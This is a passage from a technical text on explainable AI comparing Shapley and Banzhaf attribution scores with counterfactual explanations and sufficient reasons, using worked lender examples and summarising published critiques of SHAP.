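For any order of the features, let P be the set that comes before feature i. In the dual game, i receives the credit v*(P ∪ {i}) − v*(P). By the formula for dual games, this equals the credit that i receives under v when it joins the features that come after it, which are the features that come before it in the reversed order. Every order has exactly one reverse, so i's average credit over all orders is the same under v and v*.

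The argument extends to any score of the form

score of i = Σ w(|S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. Passing to the dual replaces each S by the other features outside it, so a set of size s becomes one of size n − 1 − s. The score stays the same for every v if w(s) = w(n − 1 − s). The Shapley weights s!(n − s − 1)!/n! have this symmetry, and so do the Banzhaf weights, which are all equal.

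Leave-one-out scores can change when a game is replaced by its dual, because they put all the weight on the largest set, N∖{i}. In the dual game, the weight moves to the empty set, and the score becomes v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of adding feature i alone. For lender A, the scores change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0).

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) proved that, for strict guarantees, sufficient and contrastive reasons give the same Shapley values. They let v(S) be 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, and define a second function in the same way for contrastive reasons. They extend the result to any two families of sets related by hitting-set duality, and present the theorem as new and useful outside explanation. Game theorists already call the wider property self-duality, and the theorem is the case in which v takes only the values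 0 and 1.

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for the Banzhaf value. The motive is partly practical, since contrastive reasons can be easier to enumerate than sufficient ones and it helps to know which scores can use either. The paper shows that other scores cannot, using a classifier with exactly lender A's rule. The Holler–Packel score of a feature is the share of minimal sets that contain it. The Deegan–Packel score divides the credit equally among the minimal sets, then divides each set's share equally among its members.

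| Score for signs 1, 2, 3, 4 | From lender A's sufficient reasons | From its contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 | the same |
| Banzhaf | 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | the same |
| Deegan–Packel | 5/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 | 4/12, 4/12, 2/12, 2/12 |
| Holler–Packel | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The Holler–Packel score ranks low income first when it counts sufficient reasons and the past default first when it counts contrastive ones, so anyone who uses the score has to say which kind it counts.

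*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rules out the Shapley value as a way of combining minimal sufficient reasons, because the Shapley formula also uses sets that are not minimal. The minimal sets still determine the Shapley value, because the larger sufficient sets that the formula counts are the ones that contain a minimal set.

### Two lenders with the same scores

Self-duality makes it easy to construct a second lender, B, with the same scores as lender A. Lender B rejects any application that shows sign 1, or sign 2 together with either sign 3 or sign 4. Both lenders reject the same applicant, who has all four warning signs.

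| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects if | 1 and (2 or (3 and 4)) | 1 or (2 and (3 or 4)) |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} | {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} |
| Minimal change sets | {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} | {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} |
| Shapley values | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 |

Lender B's sufficient reasons are lender A's change sets, and vice versa. Lender B's value function is therefore the dual of lender A's, so their Shapley values and Banzhaf values agree.

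Low income has by far the highest score at both lenders. An applicant who raises only their income gets the loan from lender A, but lender B still rejects them because of the past default and the missing savings and guarantor. If the default is permanent, the applicant can get a loan from lender B only by raising their income, building up savings and finding a guarantor. Of the 16 possible sets of changes, six succeed at lender A and fail at lender B: {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

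Recourse is the advice an applicant needs to get a different decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues raised the problem with a credit denial in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. The applicant cannot learn from the weights whether changing one of these features would be enough, whether both must change, or whether even that would fail. An example with two warning signs proves the point for Shapley values. One lender rejects only applicants with both signs, and another rejects applicants with either. For an applicant with both signs, each sign has a Shapley value of 1/2 under either lender's rule, but the applicant needs to change only one sign for the first lender and both for the second.

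The Shapley values alone therefore do not determine, in general, whether a given set of changes would reverse a decision. Lenders A and B have the same four Shapley values, but the changes in {1} reverse one lender's decision and not the other's. Better estimates would not help, because these values are exact. Treating correlated features differently would not help either, because both calculations use the same fixed replacement values.

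Scores can still reveal recourse in some cases. If extra warning signs can never help an applicant, and one sign has a Shapley value of 1 while the others have 0, changing that sign alone reverses the decision. Some rules are also their own duals, such as the earlier rule that requires six of eleven conditions. For an applicant who meets all eleven, any six are enough to guarantee approval if kept and to reverse it if lost.

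Leave-one-out scores distinguish lender A from lender B, since low income scores 1 at A and 0 at B. But they test only one change at a time, so they don't distinguish lender B from a stricter lender that rejects anyone with even one warning sign. All four scores are 0 at both, although a higher income and a clean record are enough for approval at lender B, while the stricter lender would require the applicant to eliminate all four signs.

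## What a formal comparison with attribution scores requires

Lenders A and B, whose models give an applicant the same Shapley values but require different changes, show that scores can leave out information that change sets contain. Many apparent disagreements between the two kinds of explanation have a simpler cause: the methods asked the model different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends tracing a disagreement between attribution methods to their axioms, their value functions or the paths they follow from one input to another. Comparing scores with change sets requires five things to match:

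- the input, described by the same features
- the replacement values
- the quantity queried, either the output f or the decision F
- the total that the scores share out
- the rule that translates sets into scores

### How a mismatch looks like a disagreement

Software often breaks the first condition, that both explanations use the same features. A loan form may record housing as "own", "rent" or "free". A counterfactual treats this as one feature, whereas SHAP usually receives three yes-or-no columns and scores each separately. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, point out that such scores describe a different set of features and are not comparable with scores for the original ones. Housing can then seem unimportant because its credit is split among three columns. Adding the three scores does not solve the problem, since the sum can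 differ from the Shapley value of housing as a single feature.

A feature can look irrelevant when its attribution score uses a different replacement value from the counterfactual. For the earlier applicant who earns £20,000, income scored 0 when the mean replaced it and 1/4 under the marginal rule. It scores 1 when the counterfactual's £35,000 replaces it. The score of 0 does not contradict the counterfactual, because the two compare the applicant's income with different amounts.

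Attribution scores can differ depending on whether they explain the estimated risk f or the decision F. Suppose a lender rejects everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 0.5, and an applicant's risk is 0.9. A higher income alone would lower it to 0.55, more savings alone to 0.8, and both together to 0.4, so the applicant needs both changes. With these new values as replacements, the Shapley values of f are 0.375 for income and 0.125 for savings, while those of F are 1/2 each. Both changes are necessary to reverse the decision, even though income has more effect on the risk, so comparing the counterfactual with the scores for f could wrongly suggest that the counterfactual exaggerates the role of savings.

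The totals also differ. The scores for f add up to 0.5, the fall in risk, and those for F add up to 1. If we instead give each changed feature a score of 1, the total is 2. An income score of 0.375 is therefore not on the same scale as an income score of 1.

Even with everything else equal, the method of converting sets to scores can change how features rank. In an example from *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, an approved loan has three minimal sufficient reasons: age together with the loan's purpose, the credit score alone, and the bank balance alone. Counting the sets that contain each feature gives all four features the same score, but dividing each set's weight equally among its features gives the credit score and the bank balance each twice the score of age or purpose.

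### Counterfactuals as the background data

The marginal rule takes its replacement values from a collection of cases called the background data, normally the training data. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use counterfactuals instead. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, calculates Shapley values from

v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′_N∖S) over all x′ in X′

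where X′ is a set of counterfactuals for x. In their tests, X′ consists of the 100 nearest people in the training data who received the other decision, so every x′ is a real case.

This choice changes what the scores explain. With the training data as background, they explain how an applicant differs from typical applicants, many of whom the lender also rejected. With only accepted applicants as background, the scores are closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know, but some of those accepted may be in a very different financial position. With nearby counterfactuals, the scores explain why the lender rejected this applicant and accepted similar people. In one illustration by Albini, Long and colleagues, a feature appeared to protect the applicant against rejection when they used the training data but counted towards the rejection when they used counterfactuals.

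Counterfactual SHAP scores divide up the difference between an applicant and a chosen background group of accepted people, which is what a comparison with counterfactuals needs. Like nearest counterfactuals, the method does not fully remove a feature, because the background depends on x. Its scores therefore do not estimate what the model would do without knowing the applicant's income.

Shapley values also fail to indicate whether a feature should rise or fall. Albini, Long and colleagues add a sign for each feature, which they call a derived trend:

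trend of i = sign of (average of x′ᵢ over X′ − xᵢ)

For the earlier patients with heart rates of 120 and 50, the trends would be −1 and +1. A trend does not show the size of a change, and it can hide alternatives. If half of the counterfactuals raise a feature and the other half lower it by the same amount, the trend is 0, although either change would alter the prediction.

### Counting how often a feature changes

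Scores can also come directly from counterfactuals. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change it. They assume that features that change more often are more important. To reduce the effect of choosing any one number of counterfactuals, they generate different numbers, typically from one to eight, and average the results.

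Lender A's minimal change sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. With one counterfactual for each, the frequencies of the four signs are

(1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The past default ranks first because it appears in two sets, but changing it alone is never enough, whereas raising income alone is. The frequencies add up to 5/3, the average number of changes per counterfactual.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) modifies both kinds of score so that all five conditions hold.

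| Condition | How they meet it |
|---|---|
| Input | one input x, with F(x) = 1 |
| Replacement values | the same set X′ of counterfactuals for both scores |
| Quantity queried | F, for both |
| Total shared out | 1, for both |
| Translation | each counterfactual gives 1/\|C\| to every feature in its change set C, and the results are averaged |

For the attribution scores, they replace f with F in Counterfactual SHAP and call the result Binary CF-SHAP. Its scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). Here v(N) is 1 because keeping every feature preserves the original decision, and v(∅) is 0 because keeping none gives the counterfactuals, which all receive the other decision.

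On the counterfactual side, they divide each counterfactual's credit by its number of changes. For lender A, {1} gives (1, 0, 0, 0), {2, 3} gives (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and {2, 4} gives (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The average is

(1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6)

Low income and the past default now tie for first place.

These modifications are not enough if a counterfactual contains superfluous changes. Suppose the form also records the applicant's favourite colour, and a counterfactual removes all four warning signs and changes the colour. Normalised frequency gives each of the five features 1/5, while binary CF-SHAP gives the signs 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the colour 0. The scores differ because normalised frequency reflects only whether a feature changed, while the Shapley calculation also includes partial versions of the change.

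### When the two scores are equal

Albini, Sharma and colleagues therefore require counterfactuals to be maximally sparse. Resetting any one or more of the changed features to their original values must restore the original decision. Despite the name, a maximally sparse counterfactual need not change the fewest possible features. Lender A's {2, 3} qualifies, although {1} is smaller. The condition also applies only to the new values in x′, so a counterfactual with slightly higher income and savings can be maximally sparse even if a much higher income alone would have been enough.

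They prove that if every counterfactual in X′ is maximally sparse, the Binary CF-SHAP values equal the normalised frequencies. This holds for any model and any method of finding the counterfactuals.

The proof for a single counterfactual x′ with change set C follows from the random-order definition of the Shapley value. We start from x′ and return the features to their original values one at a time, in a random order.

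1. Features outside C have the same values in x and x′, so returning them changes nothing and they score 0.
2. Until the first feature in C returns, the input is still x′ and v = 0.
3. When that feature returns, maximal sparsity guarantees that the original decision does too, so v rises to 1. It stays there however many other features follow.
4. The first feature in C to return therefore receives the whole credit. Each of the |C| features is equally likely to be first, so each scores 1/|C|.

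These are the normalised frequencies for one counterfactual. With several counterfactuals, v is the average of their individual value functions. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are the averages of the scores for each counterfactual, which completes the proof.

Lender A's counterfactual for {2, 3} leaves signs 1 and 4 in place. Restoring either the past default, which gives {1, 2, 4}, or little savings, which gives {1, 3, 4}, leads to a rejection. Each of these two signs comes first in half of the orders, so it scores 1/2. The next table compares the scores for the same applicant and lender.

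| Calculation | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Sign 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency, three minimal change sets | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Normalised frequency, three minimal change sets | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Binary CF-SHAP, the same three counterfactuals | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley values, all four signs removed | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Normalised frequency, all four signs removed | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

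The second and third rows agree, as the theorem requires. The fourth differs from the third only because it uses other replacement values. The last two rows use the same replacement values but disagree because removing all four signs is not maximally sparse. (The paper illustrates its argument with a rule identical to lender A's, but lists {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} as the maximally sparse change sets. Those are the sufficient reasons. The mistake does not affect the theorem.)

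The equality relies on maximal sparsity, which excludes cases where some changes matter more than others. Those are the cases in which Shapley values are more informative than a count. Within each remaining counterfactual, all the changed features have equal Shapley values. The theorem therefore identifies when the Shapley calculation adds nothing to counting, but it does not show that counts can replace Shapley values in general.

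Maximal sparsity is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. For example, suppose a lender rejects anyone with at least two of three warning signs, and a counterfactual removes all three. One of the changes is unnecessary, but the signs play identical roles, so both methods give each sign 1/3. Albini, Sharma and colleagues also state a weaker condition that holds exactly when the two methods give equal scores for a single counterfactual. They acknowledge that enforcing it amounts to requiring equal Shapley values, so it helps little in practice.

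A search can reduce any counterfactual to a maximally sparse one by undoing some of its changes. The search in the paper undoes changes one at a time, follows each branch until the original decision returns, and selects the result that requires the least change. In some models, undoing a further change would flip the decision again, so the search misses the smaller change set and its result may not satisfy the theorem's condition. Undoing changes can also make a counterfactual less realistic, as in the data where income and savings always rise together.

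### Other ways to divide the credit

Albini, Sharma and colleagues show that the equality extends beyond the Shapley value to any score that gives each feature in C exactly 1/|C| and all others 0. They name the Banzhaf, Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel scores as examples, though two of these need a qualification.

The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set of other features. A feature in C makes a difference only in sets where none of the other |C| − 1 changed features has returned, which are a fraction 1/2^(|C|−1) of all sets. With two changed features, each gets 1/2, as required. With three, each gets 1/4, so the total is 3/4 instead of 1. The Banzhaf values for each counterfactual must therefore be divided by their sum before they match.

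The Holler–Packel score depends on which sets one counts. Restoring any single feature in C to its original value preserves the original decision, so there are |C| minimal sets that preserve the decision, and each changed feature belongs to one of them. Each feature then scores 1/|C|. If one counts change sets instead, C is the only set, and every feature in it scores 1. The Deegan–Packel score is 1/|C| in both cases.

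The same scores can summarise a complete list of change sets. Lender A's raw frequencies are the Holler–Packel scores of its contrastive reasons, and its normalised frequencies are their Deegan–Packel scores. They match only if the list has one counterfactual for each minimal change set. If a search returns ten counterfactuals that differ only in how much they raise income, and one that raises savings, income looks ten times as important as savings, although there are only two change sets.

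Biradar and colleagues avoid this repetition by calculating scores from the minimal change sets. Their value function equals 1 if some new values for the features in S flip the decision, so it does not depend on a particular x′. They also propose a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest change set that contains the feature. For lender A, this gives (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Low income ranks first because changing it alone can flip the decision, but the score does not reflect that the past default belongs to two minimal change sets.

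They also prove that a score cannot have all of the following properties:

- It depends only on the minimal change sets that contain the feature.
- It treats features with the same role alike.
- It gives 0 to features in no minimal change set.
- It always adds up to 1.

A case with two features shows why. If {1} is the only change set, feature 1 must score 1. If {2} is also a change set, feature 1 still belongs to the same sets as before, so it must still score 1. But feature 2 now has the same role and must also score 1, which makes the total 2. Normalised frequencies add up to 1 only because one feature's score can fall when another gains a change set.

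The choice of score matters when an analyst compares two models. In a loan example from Biradar and colleagues, a rejected applicant has four minimal change sets, and age appears in three of them. Removing two of the lender's approval rules leaves two change sets, both containing age. The Holler–Packel score of age, in a version that divides by a constant, falls from 0.375 to 0.25 because age appears in fewer change sets. Its Shapley value rises from 0.417 to 0.667 because the applicant can no longer be approved without a change in age.

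### The size of each change

None of these counts considers how far a feature has to move. In an example from Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, a model returns 1 if

0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5

and the input is (1, 1). Lowering x₁ by 0.12 flips the decision, and so does lowering x₂ by 0.51. With one counterfactual of each kind, both features have a normalised frequency of 1/2. By the theorem, their Binary CF-SHAP values are also 1/2. The two methods agree, but neither reveals that x₂ must change more than four times as much.

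*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides the difference in numerical output, f(x′) − f(x), among the changed features. The ordinary Shapley value runs the model only on inputs in which each feature has its old or new value. If two features have an effect only in combination, it splits that effect equally. Aumann-SHAP instead divides each feature's change into m small steps, treats each step as a player in a cooperative game, and adds up the Shapley values of each feature's steps.

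For f(x) = x₁²x₂, changing both features from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but changing either one alone from (0, 0) has no effect.

| Steps per feature | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| more and more | approaches 2/3 | approaches 1/3 |

The first feature gains credit because of how the output changes between the two endpoints. Squaring x₁ makes its later steps count for more. As the steps get smaller, the scores approach those of Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line between two inputs. On a German credit dataset, using smaller steps changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases.

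This approach needs inputs between the old and new values. A category such as "rent" has no halfway point to "own", so Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the model's outputs at the two endpoints. Their scores also no longer equal normalised frequencies, because the features in a maximally sparse counterfactual can now receive different shares. The path between the two inputs affects the scores, but a reader who sees only the scores does not learn how much the income has to rise.

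### Necessity and sufficiency from actual causality

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also propose a way to connect counterfactual explanations with attribution scores without counting changes. They draw on computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what effects such causes usually have. Here, the event is the model's decision, and the possible causes are the input's feature values.

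A but-for cause is another name for a subset-minimal contrastive reason, so lender A's but-for causes are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The definition of an actual cause is looser because it allows some other features to change first, as long as the decision stays the same. For example, if we remove the past default, lender A still rejects the applicant because of signs 1, 3 and 4. Removing little savings as well would then change the decision, so little savings is an actual cause of the rejection. By the same reasoning, all four signs are actual causes, so this definition alone cannot rank them.

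Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues therefore measure how often a set of feature values is a cause and how often it guarantees the decision:

- α, the necessity: the probability that the values are a cause of the decision, given an input that has them and receives that decision
- β, the sufficiency: the probability of the decision when the features are set to these values and the others vary

Suppose all 16 combinations of lender A's signs are equally likely, and only but-for causes count.

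| Sign | Necessity α | Sufficiency β |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low income | 1 | 5/8 |
| 2, past default | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3, little savings | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| 4, no guarantor | 1/3 | 3/8 |

The past default, for instance, appears in four of the five combinations that lead to a rejection. In three of those four, removing it alone leads to an approval, so α = 3/4. These figures describe rejected applicants in general. If the other features are instead fixed at their values for the applicant with all four signs, α becomes 1 for low income and 0 for the other signs, the same as the leave-one-out scores. A formal comparison must therefore also average both measures over the same set of cases.

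Computing α and β exactly is too slow for most models, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues estimate them with a counterfactual search. The search's success rate is the share of requested counterfactuals it finds. The necessity of a set S is the success rate when only the features in S may change. The sufficiency of S is the success rate when every feature may change, minus the success rate when S stays fixed. For lender A, if the search never misses, fixing low income alone gives a sufficiency of 0, because better savings and a clean record still lead to approval. Fixing both low income and the past default gives 1, since no counterfactual remains. Both estimates depend on how good the search is. If it misses a counterfactual that exists while S is fixed, S looks more sufficient than it is.

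Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual methods focus on necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency. Self-duality makes this distinction less clear than it seems for Shapley values. If SHAP and a counterfactual score disagree, the difference must come from the replacement values, the quantity queried or how each method combines its results.

The framework assumes that any feature can change without affecting the others. It also treats small and large changes alike if both flip the decision.

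### Choosing the context explicitly

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn several of the matching conditions into explicit settings. A user of their framework specifies four things:

- the model's yes-or-no decision F
- a context, which is a probability distribution over inputs z
- a list of factors, which are properties an input may have, such as a low income
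- an order of preference among the factors, for example for fewer or cheaper changes

For a factor c and a decision y, they define

sufficiency = Pr(F(z) = y given that c holds)

necessity = Pr(c holds given that F(z) = y)

With lender A's 16 combinations as the context, low income has a sufficiency for rejection of 5/8 and a necessity of 1. Low income together with a past default has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 4/5, because one of the five rejected combinations, {1, 3, 4}, lacks the past default. Adding {1, 3, 4} as a second factor raises the combined necessity to 1, so the two factors cover every rejection.

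The past default alone has a necessity of 4/5 here but 3/4 in the previous table. Watson and colleagues measure what share of rejected applicants have a past default, while Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues measure how often removing it would reverse the rejection. The data and the lender are the same, so a reader who compared the two scores only because both are called "necessity" would wrongly conclude that they disagree.

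Several explanation methods fit this framework. When v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same, it is the sufficiency of keeping S for the original decision. With this v, a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to sufficiency. An anchor's precision is also a sufficiency. A counterfactual corresponds to the most preferred factor whose sufficiency for the opposite decision reaches a threshold τ. The framework relates scores and counterfactuals through a single measure, but this does not imply that they rank features in the same way. Proving that they do would require further conditions, such as those of Albini, Sharma and colleagues.

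Watson and colleagues also provide an algorithm, LENS, which goes through the factors in order of preference and returns those that reach τ, unless a more preferred factor already covers them. If the probabilities are exact, it finds all such factors and no others. But it needs a complete list of feature subsets, so it suits only problems with few features. Numerical outputs first have to be converted to yes-or-no decisions, which loses information about their size.

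The context can include causal links between features. Counterfactual SHAP, the frequency scores and the measures of Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues leave these links out and treat each feature as something a person can change by itself, although a new job, for example, may also raise someone's savings. Watson and colleagues give the example of a rejected 23-year-old in a German credit dataset. When they treated the features as independent, the suggested changes included a highly skilled job, at a cost of 1, and a shorter loan, at a cost of 1.25. When they used an assumed causal model that passed each change on to other features, the lowest-cost change was to turn 24, at a cost of 0.07. They set τ to 0 in this example, so a suggested change did not have to work reliably. The example therefore shows how much causal assumptions can alter the list of changes, but not that the applicant would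 get the loan at 24.

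## High scores for features that no minimal set contains

Explanation methods can disagree about how much each feature matters and still agree about which features matter at all. It seems reasonable that a feature should score zero exactly when no minimal set contains it. Shapley values often violate this requirement when v is an average output, as it is under the marginal and conditional rules. Because of this, one group of researchers rejected the scores altogether and later proposed a different v.

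### Relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is relevant to a decision if at least one minimal sufficient reason contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. By the hitting-set duality, the relevant features are also exactly those that appear in at least one minimal contrastive reason. If a feature i is removed from a minimal sufficient reason, the remaining set shares no feature with some minimal contrastive reason, so that contrastive reason must contain i. The same argument works with the two kinds of reason swapped.

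Whether a feature is relevant depends on the input. The classifier "x₁ or not x₂" returns 1 at (1, 1) because x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. The only minimal sufficient reason is {1}, so x₂ is irrelevant. At (0, 0) the classifier also returns 1, but x₂ is the only relevant feature.

### A score for an irrelevant feature

With all four inputs of "x₁ or not x₂" equally likely, the probability that F = 1 at (1, 1) was 3/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with only x₂ known, and 1 with x₁ known. If v is this probability, averaging over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values

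φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1/2) = 3/8

φ₂ = ½(1/2 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = −1/8

The irrelevant feature x₂ scores −1/8. This score comes entirely from the ordering in which x₂ enters first, while x₁ is still unknown. If x₁ enters first, the decision is already certain, so x₂ adds nothing.

Ignoring negative scores would not solve the problem. Consider a classifier that returns 1 if x₁ = 1, or if x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. At (1, 1, 1), the only minimal sufficient reason is again {1}, but x₂ has a Shapley value of +1/24. Learning x₂ = 1 raises the probability that the classifier returns 1 from 5/8 to 3/4 when x₁ and x₃ are both unknown.

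### A zero for a relevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that the opposite error can also occur, with a relevant feature getting a score of 0. One of their classifiers returns the value of x₂ if x₁ = 1, and the value of x₃ if x₁ = 0. At (1, 1, 1) it returns 1, and the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. The table shows how x₁ still gets a Shapley value of 0.

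| Known before x₁ | Probability that F = 1 before | After | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 3/4 | 1 | 1/6 | +1/24 |
| x₃ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/24 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The feature x₁ determines which of the other features matters, just as the troponin level determines which scan a doctor examines. Knowing x₁ helps if x₂ = 1 is already known and hurts if only x₃ = 1 is known. These effects cancel exactly, so x₁ gets a score of 0, and a reader cannot tell from that score whether the model uses x₁ at all.

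Both errors can occur in the same prediction. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a classifier with four features that returns 0 at (0, 0, 1, 1). The minimal sufficient reasons for this prediction are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 4 scores 0 despite being in the second set, and the irrelevant feature 3, which is in neither, scores 0.083.

### How common the errors are

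Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs of each.

| Error | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% |

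These percentages overstate how often the more serious errors occur, because a function counts even if the error occurs on only one of its 16 inputs. The researchers recorded 105,184 cases in which an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, so this happened for at most a tenth of the roughly one million combinations of function and input.

In more than 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature outscored every relevant one. In one of these cases, the function returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. It also returns 1 at an input with x₁ = 0, where x₁ scores −0.172 and the three relevant features score 0.120 each. The value x₁ = 0 cannot help guarantee an output of 1, because x₁ = 1 guarantees it alone. But x₁ = 0 is strong evidence against an output of 1 while the other features are unknown, so x₁ receives the largest score in absolute value.

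Most of these functions are arbitrary, so Huang and Marques-Silva also tested models derived from decision trees trained on six public datasets. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 3 to 59 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset. No relevant feature scored zero. The ranking error therefore also occurs outside contrived functions, although these models were small, with six to ten features.

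The SHAP software made additional errors because it only estimates Shapley values. It ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for 3.5 per cent of 3,200 inputs, though a single swapped pair was enough to count as a mismatch.

### Numerical outputs

A possible objection is that yes-or-no functions are a special case. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond with regression models, which predict a number. In their simplest example, the output depends on two yes-or-no features:

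| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. For regression, a set is sufficient if fixing it keeps the output within a chosen tolerance, which here must be small enough to distinguish 1 from the other outputs. The average output is 1 − α with nothing known, 1 + α with only x₂ known, and 1 once x₁ is known. Adding x₁ therefore changes the average by +α if it is added first and by −α if it is added second, so its score is 0. The score of x₂ is ½(2α) + ½(0) = α. Since α can be any number except 0, the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

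They then construct models with continuous features that have the same four averages and thus the same scores. Some of these models are Lipschitz continuous, meaning the output can change by only a limited amount per unit of change in the input. Researchers use this property to make networks more robust. Other models can be differentiated as many times as required. For yes-or-no classifiers, they prove that the irrelevant feature can have the highest score whenever there are at least four features.

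These proofs show that mild conditions, such as a smooth output, do not prevent the errors. Despite the word "pervasively" in the title, the proofs do not establish how often the errors occur in regression models used in practice.

### What a score of zero should mean

The scores can be defended even if all these calculations are correct. With the usual value function, a Shapley value measures how learning a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over what else might be known. The score of −1/8 for x₂ is correct in that sense. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, and a feature that never contributes to such a guarantee can still change the expected output.

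The dummy property supports this defence. A feature that the model never uses always scores zero if the features are independent. The model "x₁ or not x₂" does use x₂, which determines the output whenever x₁ = 0. The feature x₂ is irrelevant only to the decision at (1, 1).

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make a more general argument of this kind. They define several senses in which a feature can be unimportant. For example, the model may never use the feature, or the feature may be statistically independent of the outcome, add no information to the other features, or have no causal effect on the outcome. These senses coincide under some assumptions and differ under others. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should test two methods against each other only if both are known to measure unimportance in the same sense. By that standard, comparing Shapley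 values with relevance shows that the two differ, but not that either is wrong.

The critics reply that users have been told otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva point to an early paper on Shapley explanations, in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of 0 for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". That phrase could refer to the model in general or to the particular decision, and someone who has just been refused a loan will probably assume it means the decision. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also prove that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example, with distance measured by the number of changed features, exactly when it is relevant. A person who wants a different decision therefore never needs to change an irrelevant feature, however high its score. The defence of the scores is sound, but it works only if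 the reader knows which value function produced them.

Relevance also has a weakness, because it ignores how often a feature matters. Suppose a classifier with ten yes-or-no features returns 1 if x₁ = 1 or if the other nine are all 1. At the input where every feature is 1, the minimal sufficient reasons are {1} and {2, …, 10}, so all ten features are relevant. Yet if all inputs are equally likely, the nine are all 1 in only one input out of 512. The usual Shapley values reflect this, with about 0.40 for x₁ and 0.01 for each of the others, while a list of relevant features treats all ten alike.

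Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) had already described the underlying problem in *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations*, arguing that even a very simple model can have two valid ground truths, one for Shapley methods and another for methods that look for minimal sufficient subsets. For example, the classifier in which x₁ selects between x₂ and x₃ has Shapley values of 0, 3/8 and 1/8 at (1, 1, 1), and its minimal sufficient reasons there are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Both answers are exact, but a benchmark that treats either as the ground truth would count the other as an error.

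### Replacing the value function

The critics have changed their view of what causes the problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the calculation includes sets of features it should leave out. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem entirely to the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats that conclusion, which brings the critics close to Sundararajan and Najmi's earlier observation that each value function has its own unique Shapley values.

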